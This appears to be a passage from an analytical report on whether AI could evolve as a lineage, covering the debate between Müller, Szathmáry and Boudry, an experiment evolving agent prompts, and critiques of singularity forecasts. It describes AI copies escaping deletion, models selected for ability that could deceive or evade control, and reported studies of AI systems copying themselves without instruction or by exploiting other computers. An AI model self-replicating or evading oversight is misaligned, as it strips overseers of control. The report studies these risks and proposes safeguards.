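Müller and his co-authors think the point at which AI can evolve greater complexity without further help is a more important threshold than artificial general intelligence, the focus of much of the debate about AI risk. Artificial general intelligence means AI that at least matches people across all kinds of thinking. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria poisoned much of the early living world with oxygen merely by growing. An AI system that copied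 itself efficiently could similarly take resources that people need, without any plan to harm them.

Attempts to control such a system could make it harder to control. Suppose that one copy in a million has a heritable trait that lets it escape deletion, and that each clean-up deletes 99.9% of the others. If the survivors multiply between clean-ups, the escaping type makes up about one in a thousand copies after the first clean-up, half after the second and 99.9% after the third. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way. Szathmáry's team concludes that human control of AI reproduction must be complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

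They also think that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. Selecting cows for more milk does not make them better at escaping, but developers select AI for greater cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people or avoid their control.

Their case for calling this a possible major transition rests on three signs. AI is becoming more complex, adapters and merges provide new ways to pass on traits, and teams of agents are beginning to work as larger units. The evidence is weakest for the teams. Lo and Zhao report, for example, that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Roughly 10,000 agents reached it in about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it in the proof-checking language Lean. The agents shared findings and built on one another's work, but to be an evolutionary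 individual, a team would also have to produce new teams that inherited its way of working.

Müller and his co-authors acknowledge that AI has not crossed two thresholds, since people still maintain the machines it needs and its evolution is not yet open-ended.

### Boudry's reply

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in a letter to the same journal in July 2026. His *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes the same case at greater length. He argues that today's AI is domesticated because people control its reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that, by that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam unsupervised. Companies and users mostly want helpful and obedient AI, so they select for those traits.

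In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that superintelligent AI reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. The dispute is mainly about how close AI is to that point.

One test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the more successful versions produce further versions. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry rightly replies that scores on two sets of programming tasks, both chosen by people, largely determine which agents have offspring. So although the agents are unusual in redesigning themselves, they do not control their own reproduction.

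The disagreement is harder to settle for open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and share. Müller and his co-authors say that so many users, hobbyists and competitors now choose among the variants that the process looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, and that medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without any central plan. This is a good answer as long as people choose the traits they want, but it is less convincing if software automatically promotes whichever variant attracts the most attention, because the trait that spreads may then be one that nobody wanted.

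Boudry also points out that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves, so it is a poor guide to agents that write code and operate other computers.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even careful breeding can go wrong, because developers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. If a model fails dangerously once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has only a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but 100 million uses would produce about 100 failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also selected by outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because one badly bred dog can do limited damage, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaw.

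Boudry also disagrees with Müller and colleagues about deception. He thinks that language models produce deceptive text because they imitate human writing, and that they have no interests of their own. In his view, real deception requires a history in which deceivers left more descendants. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or from training. They seem right about the risk, and Boudry grants that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

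The strongest new evidence in the reply by Müller and his co-authors comes from two studies of AI systems that copied themselves. In one study, the systems did so without an explicit instruction. In the other, they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and his co-authors argue that a system with such abilities could enter an ecosystem scenario however it acquired them, and they do not claim that the abilities evolved.

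Given the possible harm, they say that society should act before the evidence is conclusive. Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm, citing opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He expects uncontrolled AI to lead to an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping the defenders. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

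Boudry describes the present more accurately, because people still choose nearly all the AI systems that get copied. But his argument gives little reason to be confident about how long this will last. Wolves lost their independence over many generations of domestication, whereas an AI agent could become independent as soon as it could keep copying itself on unsupervised computers.

### Evolving agents in a simulated market

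Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what happens when agents evolve under simple economic rules. Each population had 20 agents, which all used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem that involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

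Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. In one market they paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other they paid no fine, but were charged one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it by picking one of the five most profitable survivors and having the language model rewrite that survivor's prompt with some variation. The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds.

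A third population had no payments, and the experimenters removed two agents at random each round. This control was needed because the language model might tend to rewrite prompts in a particular direction even without selection. The experimenters ran each version ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Average tokens, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
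| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Selection was so strong because, under the rules, an average agent in the first round lost about 210 units in either market, enough to bankrupt it within five rounds. The prompts that survived in the market with expensive errors told agents to work step by step and check their calculations. In the market with expensive tokens, the surviving prompts told them to write as little as possible, and in eight of the ten runs all the final agents descended from a single founder.

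Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though the market did not reward wrong answers. Agents that wrote out less of their reasoning saved money but made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Biologists call such features correlated traits because selection on one also changes the other.

Accuracy also seemed to rise without selection, from 38% to 67%, but with only ten runs the change was not statistically significant. If the rewriting favours careful prompts, part of the improvement in the accuracy market may have come from the rewriting rather than from selection. That tendency cannot explain the result in the token market, where accuracy fell.

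The experiment partly supports both sides of the dispute. It was a breeder scenario, since the agents did not copy themselves and the experimenters set the rules, but breeding still produced a harmful trait that nobody had deliberately selected. The harm was easy to predict and see, so a less obvious correlation, such as one between persuasiveness and dishonesty, would better test whether breeders can keep control.

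The direction of change may also depend on the model. In an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, which Pilgrim and his co-authors discuss, agents played a game of giving over ten generations, and the more successful half of each generation survived. Cooperation increased among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and declined with GPT-4o. The experiment did not control for bias in how agents wrote new strategies.

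### Today's systems against the conditions

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes judging an AI system by whether it can "become a lineage". The paper lists five properties: copying without human help, lasting inheritance, ways to vary, selection pressures, and access to outside resources. The table adds the two thresholds that Müller and his co-authors say AI has not crossed.

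| Condition | Systems in late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying without human help | Agents have copied themselves in tests, but people and companies make nearly all lasting copies | Only in tests |
| Inheritance | Copies keep their parent's weights, prompts, adapters and code | Yes |
| Variation | Developers and agents retrain models, merge them and rewrite prompts or code | Yes |
| Selection | Tests, sales and users' choices affect which versions spread | Yes, mostly as breeding |
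| Outside resources | Many agents can use browsers, programming tools and online services that people provide | Partly |
| Self-maintenance | People supply the chips, electricity and repairs | No |
| Open-ended evolution | Experiments mostly stay within limits that people set | No |

The way companies build models also limits evolution. A company may run many copies of one model, but their weights are identical, so selection among the copies can't improve the weights. The weights differ between versions, but companies often train a major new model from fresh weights. The new model then inherits data, code and methods from earlier models through the engineers who reuse them. Descent among open-weight models is more like biological descent, because users can modify a model's weights and publish the result for others to modify again.

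Prompts and stored memories can change much faster than weights, so evolution is most likely to begin with them. Whether such changes would keep accumulating is uncertain. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* finds that in most loops where AI systems improve themselves without human help, the improvement soon levels off.

### Proposed safeguards

Most of the measures that Müller and his co-authors propose are meant to block one of the conditions for evolution. An AI system would need human approval before deploying or hosting itself. Developers would record where adapters and merged models came from and review them before use. Routine tests for deception would make deceptive versions less likely to spread. Müller and his co-authors also recommend licences, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system.

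Rana and Singh want regulators to set specific limits, such as a ban on agents that acquire computing power or deploy themselves without supervision. Under their proposal, developers would keep records of descent for prompts, memories and tools as well as models, and would be able to revoke particular versions of an agent.

Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on the most important measure. But complete control will be difficult because nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded. If partial control selects for escape, as Müller and his co-authors argue, preventing self-copying should work better than trying to delete the copies afterwards.

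### Humans and AI as one individual

The individuality criterion requires a new, larger whole, so AI would not meet it just by evolving independently. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks people and AI could form such a whole. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he argues that an outside structure can make a pair evolve as a unit before its members have any tendency to do so. He calls this scaffolding.

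He illustrates it with an experiment on two strains of one bacterium, which differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The experimenters put mixtures into 60 wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and started two new ones from each of the rest, using samples of about 100 cells. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both strains persisted. The wells and the experimenters' choices made the communities reproduce and compete as units, although the strains had not evolved any partnership.

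Rainey imagines a society that gives each child an AI system copied from those its parents used, and requires everyone to carry one. Person-AI pairs would then differ from one another, and their offspring would resemble them. If some pairs had more children because the partners worked well together, selection could act on the pair. Over time it would favour partners that depended on each other, and the rule might become unnecessary.

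In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg argue that growing interdependence could lead in this direction. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see: AI influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, people and AI shape each other's behaviour, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. Rainey and Hochberg envisage a future in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information. These signs are evidence of dependence but not of inheritance, which the argument also needs.

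Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, uses "autogenic" for a transition in which a lineage incorporates something it has produced. A transition involving AI would fit this description because people made AI, whereas the mitochondrion's ancestor was a separate organism before it joined its host. Transmissible cancers show that a lineage's own products can begin to evolve separately. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumour cells from one animal's body have become lineages that spread between animals. In microbe experiments, mutant cells that arose within simple groups instead became part of the groups' life cycle and helped produce new groups. Rainey describes three routes for people and AI.

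| Route | Inheritance required | Dependence required | Situation today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems that do not reproduce | People inherit genes as usual, and the AI keeps its updates; the pair has no offspring of its own | People's reproductive success depends on working with the AI | Reliance is growing, but people have children without AI |
| Separate AI lineages that join with people | Both partners reproduce, and their descendants stay associated | Their reproductive interests align, with some way to limit cheating | No established AI lineage reproduces independently |
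| AI passed from parents to children | Each child's AI derives from its parents' AI | Success depends on the combination, and each partner comes to need the other | Families may pass on devices and accounts, but no stable rule links them to descent |

Only the second and third routes could produce a new individual in Rainey's sense, which requires the pair itself to have offspring that inherit its traits. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* challenges the assumption that natural selection always needs reproduction. If the paper is right, lasting AI systems on the first route might evolve by selection, but they would still not form a whole through which people reproduced.

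Rainey's 2023 article calls some human–AI transitions "imminently realizable", but that can apply only to setting up the rule of inheritance. The bacterial experiment took 70 days for 35 rounds, whereas 35 human generations of 25 years each would take 875 years. Companies replace AI models every few months or years, so a child's inherited AI would probably change many times before the child became a parent. And if millions of families used the same few models, the human–AI pairs would differ too little for selection to have much effect.

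People also might not control the resulting individual. When the eukaryotic cell formed, the bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the host's nucleus. Rainey warns that people could likewise become essential but subordinate, even though they created their partner. Hochberg is less worried, and says such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy.

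Businesses might evolve together with AI much sooner than families do. Firms now seldom produce offspring that closely resemble them. If an AI system contained a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods, the firm's owners could copy the system to a new place and recruit staff around it. Competition would then favour firms that made successful copies of themselves, possibly within years. But employees could still leave, work elsewhere and have children independently of the firm, so the firm would be a new kind of evolving organisation, but the people in it would not undergo a transition in individuality.

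## What the criterion-based lists do to the singularity sequence

Forecasts of a singularity in this century rest on lists of milestones chosen without a strict criterion. Panov's list is the easiest to compare with the biologists' lists because it also begins with the origin of life. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, Panov (2005) names 19 "biospheric revolutions", says no exact method exists for selecting them, and offers the list as a hypothesis for discussion. A Russian version from the same year adds a twentieth event, the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

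Panov fitted the dates with the formula

*t*<sub>*n*</sub> = *t*<sub>lim</sub> − *T*/*a*<sup>*n*</sup>,

where *t*<sub>*n*</sub> is the date of event number *n*, *T* is the length of the whole series, *t*<sub>lim</sub> is the date at which the intervals reach zero, and *a* is the shrinkage factor, the number of times shorter each interval is than the one before. The best fit has a factor of 2.67, give or take 0.15, and a limit in 2004, give or take 15 years.

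Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, instead turned each interval into a rate (one event divided by the years until the next) and searched for the end date that let a simple curve best fit the rates. For Panov's events, the fitted rate in year *t* was 1.886/(2027 − *t*)<sup>1.01</sup>. This curve implies a shrinkage factor that falls from about 3 for the oldest intervals to about 2.2 for the newest, so the two fits give roughly the same pace. Their end dates differ by 23 years, although they use nearly the same data.

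The calculations below are this report's own, apart from those that name a source.

### How many of Panov's events are major transitions?

The table gives the dates that Korotayev used, with the midpoint where Panov gave a range.

| Panov's event | Date | New way to store or transmit hereditary information | New level of individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4.0 Ga | Yes | Yes |
| Oxygen crisis and spread of eukaryotes | 1.5 Ga | Only for the eukaryotic cell | Only for the eukaryotic cell |
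| Cambrian explosion | 550 Ma | Only if it stands for the first animals | Only if it stands for the first animals |
| Rise of the reptiles | 235 Ma | No | No |
| Rise of the mammals | 66 Ma | No | No |
| Spread of the apes | 22.5 Ma | No | No |
| First hominids | 4.4 Ma | No | No |
| First stone tools | 1.8 Ma | No | No |
| Fire | 650 ka | No | No |
| Standardised, symmetrical stone tools | 400 ka | No | No |
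| Neanderthal culture | 125 ka | Only if it stands for language | No |
| Upper Palaeolithic art and hunting weapons | 40 ka | No | No |
| Farming | 10.5 ka | No | No |
| Cities, states and writing | 3500 BCE | Doubtful, for writing | No |
| Empires and new philosophies | 650 BCE | No | No |
| Start of the Middle Ages | 515 CE | No | No |
| Printing and early manufacture | 1500 | Doubtful, for printing | No |
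| Steam, electricity and the telegraph | 1835 | No | No |
| Information economy | 1950 | Candidate, for digital storage | No |
| Collapse of the Communist bloc | 1991 | No | No |

Four of the 20 events remain, three of them only on a generous reading. The oxygen entry stays only because Panov's description includes the spread of eukaryotic cells. The Cambrian explosion produced the main groups of animals, but long after the first animals appeared. Panov's Neanderthal entry is about fine tools and burials, but its date is close to the 135 ka used here for language.

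Of the 16 events that disappear, 13 fall in the last 4.4 million years, about 0.1% of the time the series covers. Nine of those fall in the last 40,000 years. The series leaves out sex, plastids and insect colonies.

The seven entries from the reptiles to the symmetrical tools affect the shape of the curve most. Without them, about 550 million years separate the Cambrian explosion from Neanderthal culture, and the next interval, up to the Upper Palaeolithic, lasts 85,000 years, so the interval length drops by a factor of more than 6,000 in one step. The intervals in Panov's series shrink smoothly because these seven events, which meet neither criterion, fill the gap.

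One of the seven, symmetrical tools, also has a poor date. The oldest known hand-axes, at about 1.75 Ma, are more than four times as old as Panov's entry, a larger error than the shift of up to 30% that he says any date could undergo without harm.

All seven entries were also chosen with people in mind, and other branches of life can give a different result. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* reports that a law with a constant factor fits an acceleration in primates and two groups of dinosaurs, but a slowdown in echinoderms, the group that includes starfish and sea urchins. It states that there is no reason to expect the factor or the end date to be the same across the tree of life.

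### Does the close fit count for anything?

Korotayev has "lots of complaints" about how Panov and Modis chose, described and dated their events. He took the two lists seriously only after finding that almost the same curve fitted both. Panov and Modis had no sources in common, since Modis used Western works in English and Panov used mostly Russian ones. Only the origin of life has nearly the same name and date on both lists. Yet the curves for the two lists end only two years apart, and Korotayev's curve accounts for 99.91% of the variation in Panov's rates.

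That percentage is weaker evidence of a close fit than it looks, because the fit uses a logarithmic scale and the rates range from one event in 2.5 billion years to one in 41 years, a ratio of about 60 million to one. Random errors of 50% in every interval would still leave the figure above 99%.

The agreement between the lists is better evidence, but it has two possible explanations. The regularity may be real and appear in almost any selection of events. Or the compilers may share the habit Schmidhuber suspected, of giving equal space to ever longer stretches of the past, so that different events end up with the same spacing. If the regularity were real and general, the major transitions, which were chosen by a criterion, should show it too, and they don't. This favours the shared habit, though the list is too short to settle the matter.

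### Where the limit falls

Suppose that the latest interval lasted *g* and that each interval is 1/*a* of the one before. The intervals still to come are *g*/*a*, *g*/*a*<sup>2</sup>, *g*/*a*<sup>3</sup> and so on. Call their sum *S*. Multiplying every term by *a* adds one term, *g*, at the front, so *aS* = *g* + *S*, and therefore

*S* = *g*/(*a* − 1).

With a factor of 2, the time remaining equals the latest interval. With a factor of 3, it is half as long.

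The formula shows why Panov's series has to end about now. Its last interval, from 1950 to 1991, is 41 years. If each later interval is shorter than the one before by a factor of 2.67, the remaining intervals add up to 25 years, which puts the limit in 2016. Any list whose last interval is a few decades long will have a limit a few decades away, unless its intervals barely shrink.

The biologists' lists end with far longer intervals than the singularity sequence. The series most favourable to acceleration runs from LUCA through LECA, the first animals and the first insect colonies to language, with intervals of 2,450, 1,000, 600 and 150 million years. These intervals shrink by an average factor of 2.54 (the geometric mean). If they kept shrinking at that rate, the sequence would end 150/1.54, or about 98 million years, after language.

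The next table repeats the calculation for other series. In *Prebiological Panspermia and the Hypothesis of the Self-Consistent Galaxy Origin of Life*, Panov analyses five events, all biological, from the origin of life to the rise of the mammals. The last row uses De Castro and McShea's levels of nesting, which end with colonial animals at 480 Ma.

| Series | Intervals (million years) | Average factor | Next event due | Limit |
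|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable list of transitions | 2,450; 1,000; 600; 150 | 2.5 | 59 million years from now | 98 million years from now |
| Human line only | 2,450; 1,000; 750 | 1.8 | 415 million years from now | 930 million years from now |
| Panov's four surviving events | 2,500; 950; 550 | 2.1 | 260 million years from now | 490 million years from now |
| Panov's five biological events | 2,400; 930; 335; 169 | 2.4 | 4 million years from now | 50 million years from now |
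| Levels of nesting | 2,000; 800; 520 | 2.0 | 215 million years ago | 60 million years from now |

None of these limits is anywhere near this century. The human line would reach its limit at about the time the Earth may become too hot for complex life. The nesting series has already failed as a forecast, because the new levels it predicts at about 215, 80 and 11 Ma are not on the list.

Panov's five biological events give a limit about 50 million years from the present, or about 30 million with his own rounded factor of 2.7. Panov says this limit fits the present moment very well. That is reasonable on a scale of 4 billion years, since 50 million is only a little over 1% of it, but the limit is too imprecise to distinguish 2027 from the year 10,000,000. The precision of a date such as 2004 or 2027 comes entirely from the entries for human prehistory and history.

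### An AI transition would break the series

If AI became a major transition now, it would come 135,000 years after language. The most favourable series puts the next transition 59 million years after language, so the gap would be about 440 times too short. If language dates to 600 ka, the gap would still be about 100 times too short. On the human line, with language at 135 ka, it would be about 3,000 times too short.

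For the forecast to hold, the shrinkage factor would have to be about 1,100, so that an interval of 150 million years left only 135,000 years to go. The actual factors in the most favourable series are 2.5, 1.7 and 4.

Someone might instead add AI to the series as its newest entry and extrapolate again. The latest interval would then be 135,000 years, about 1,100 times shorter than the one before it. If the intervals kept shrinking by that factor, the limit would be about 120 years away. If they shrank by 11.6, the average factor over all five intervals, it would be about 13,000 years away. Adding AI could therefore move the limit from 98 million years away to 120 years away, so the series could hardly have been a good guide before.

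People who expect AI to transform the world soon can't cite the spacing of the major transitions as evidence, because that spacing would predict no further transition for tens of millions of years, though they may still be right.

### The case for adding cultural transitions

Defenders of acceleration can reasonably reply that language opened a second inheritance system, one much faster than genes. A useful mutation passes only from parents to children and takes many generations to spread, while a useful idea can reach a whole village in an afternoon. It would be odd if a system this fast took 59 million years to produce its next change. On this view, the biologists' lists end too early and should include the transitions since language. Panov takes this view, treating the history of the biosphere and of civilisation as one continuous process.

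The most careful attempt to join the two is by Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*. He takes seven biological transitions from the 1995 list, treats language as a "super transition" that links biology and culture, and adds seven cultural ones:

- growing crops, around 10,000 to 8000 BCE
- herding animals, at about the same time
- working copper and bronze, from about 4000 BCE
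- the plough, around 3000 BCE
- iron, common from about 1200 BCE
- industry powered by fossil fuels, around 1800
- information technology, with 2002 as the year when the world's digital storage overtook its analogue storage.

Turney wanted to know what lets evolution keep producing new things. He argues that, besides the usual conditions for natural selection, parts must be able to join into larger wholes or split off from them, and something must make the parts cooperate. These conditions apply to both cells and societies. On his account, when wolves become sheepdogs or families become cities, separate things have fused and now depend on one another.

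Turney's conditions explain what makes transitions possible and have no bearing on when they happen. He also did not use them to choose the events. The biological half of his list rests on the information criterion. The cultural half comes from the sociologists Patrick Nolan and Gerhard Lenski, who classified societies by the technology they use to get food. The intervals in a combined series are meaningful only if the events before and after language are selected by the same criterion.

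Farming does not meet the information criterion, because farmers taught their children by talking and showing, as foragers had before them. Turney describes crop growing as a symbiotic fusion of plants and people, which sounds more like a new individual. Some crops now depend on people to spread their seeds. But wheat and farmers still reproduce separately, and people can live on other food, so they are much less integrated than the mitochondrion and its host cell.

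Industry fails both criteria. A steam engine burns a new fuel, but it doesn't carry inherited information or stop the people around it from reproducing as individuals. Industry's closest biological counterpart is oxygen-producing photosynthesis, which also tapped a new source of energy and transformed the planet. The biologists left it off their list. Anyone who adds industry because of its energy should also add photosynthesis, and probably breathing oxygen, predation and grazing. All of these are new means of subsistence, the kind of change Nolan and Lenski use to divide human history. Adding them would put many more events into the long biological stretch and make the later speed-up look smaller.

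Writing is the strongest candidate of the three, although it looks more like an improvement to language than a new inheritance system. Turney notes that written language helps to make cultural changes heritable, but he does not count it as a transition. He lists it instead among the innovations that followed in societies with bronze.

Turney's cultural intervals also don't shrink steadily. The interval from language to crops is about 124,000 years, and the later ones are roughly 0, 5,000, 1,000, 1,800, 3,000 and 200 years. The pace slows between the plough and the steam engine.

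A defender could do better by applying the information criterion loosely and adding writing at about 3000 BCE, printing at 1450 and digital storage at 1950. The intervals after language are then about 130,000, 4,450 and 500 years, and they do shrink. This is probably the best version of the argument. It has two problems:

1. **The factor is nowhere near constant.** The interval before language was 150 million years, so the successive factors are about 1,150, 29 and 9, after an average of 2.5 in the biological part. No single curve with a fixed factor runs through both.
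2. **The end date depends on small choices.** With the average factor of the three cultural intervals, the limit falls in 1983, which has passed. Dating digital storage to 2002, as Turney does, moves it to about 2040.

### A faster system does not need a predictable end

The argument for acceleration combines the claim that a new inheritance system can speed up later changes with the claim that history follows a curve whose end can be calculated.

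The first claim is plausible for language and perhaps for digital information. The jump from 150 million years to thousands of years is what we would expect if culture evolves much faster than genes. But a single jump shows only that one new system was faster than the old one, so we can't use it to predict when a third system will appear or how much faster it will be.

The second claim has a poor record. According to Korotayev, the American historian Henry Adams was probably the first to calculate a date for the singularity, and in 1909 he got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko got 1981, and Panov got 2004. Modis notes in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that if his milestones had followed an exponential trend, new ones would have appeared in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none did.

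Korotayev, Grinchenko and Modis read the limit as the point where change begins to slow, not as an explosion. Panov warns that his formula describes past dates and can't seriously predict the far future. Like De Castro and McShea's curve, it also does badly when run backwards. It implies that the chemistry leading to the first organisms took 5 to 7 billion years, but the Earth's early history seems to allow less than 0.2 billion, so Panov too supposes that life came from elsewhere.

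Modis forecast a slowdown, using an S-shaped curve instead of an exponential one. The curve put the next milestone around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI and related fields. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he already counted AI as the latest milestone and expected the next around 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026) still argues that the rise in novelty may soon begin to slow. But his AI milestone came years earlier than his curve predicted, and he again chose the milestones by judging their importance, so this forecast deserves no more trust than the ones it replaces.

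World population is a clean test of both claims because nobody has to choose which events to count. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted population estimates from the year 1 to 1958 with a curve of the same form as Korotayev's. Their curve becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Korotayev presents the match with Panov's series as a sign of a common underlying process, though he grants that the dates are so close largely by coincidence.

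November 13, 2026 has now passed with just over 8 billion people alive. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the exact date was a joke about von Foerster's birthday and that the real margin of error was five and a half years. Korotayev dates the departure from the curve to the early 1970s, when growth began to slow. His version of the curve gives about 31 billion people for 2020, roughly four times the real number.

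Even the older part of the curve may not follow a single pattern. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko finds that from 10,000 BCE population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,440 years, and only gradually began to grow faster than that. Growth accelerated again around 1700.

Population growth did accelerate, and a common explanation is that more people produced more inventions, which supported more people. The end date was still wrong because growth depended on how many children people chose to have, which the equation did not include.
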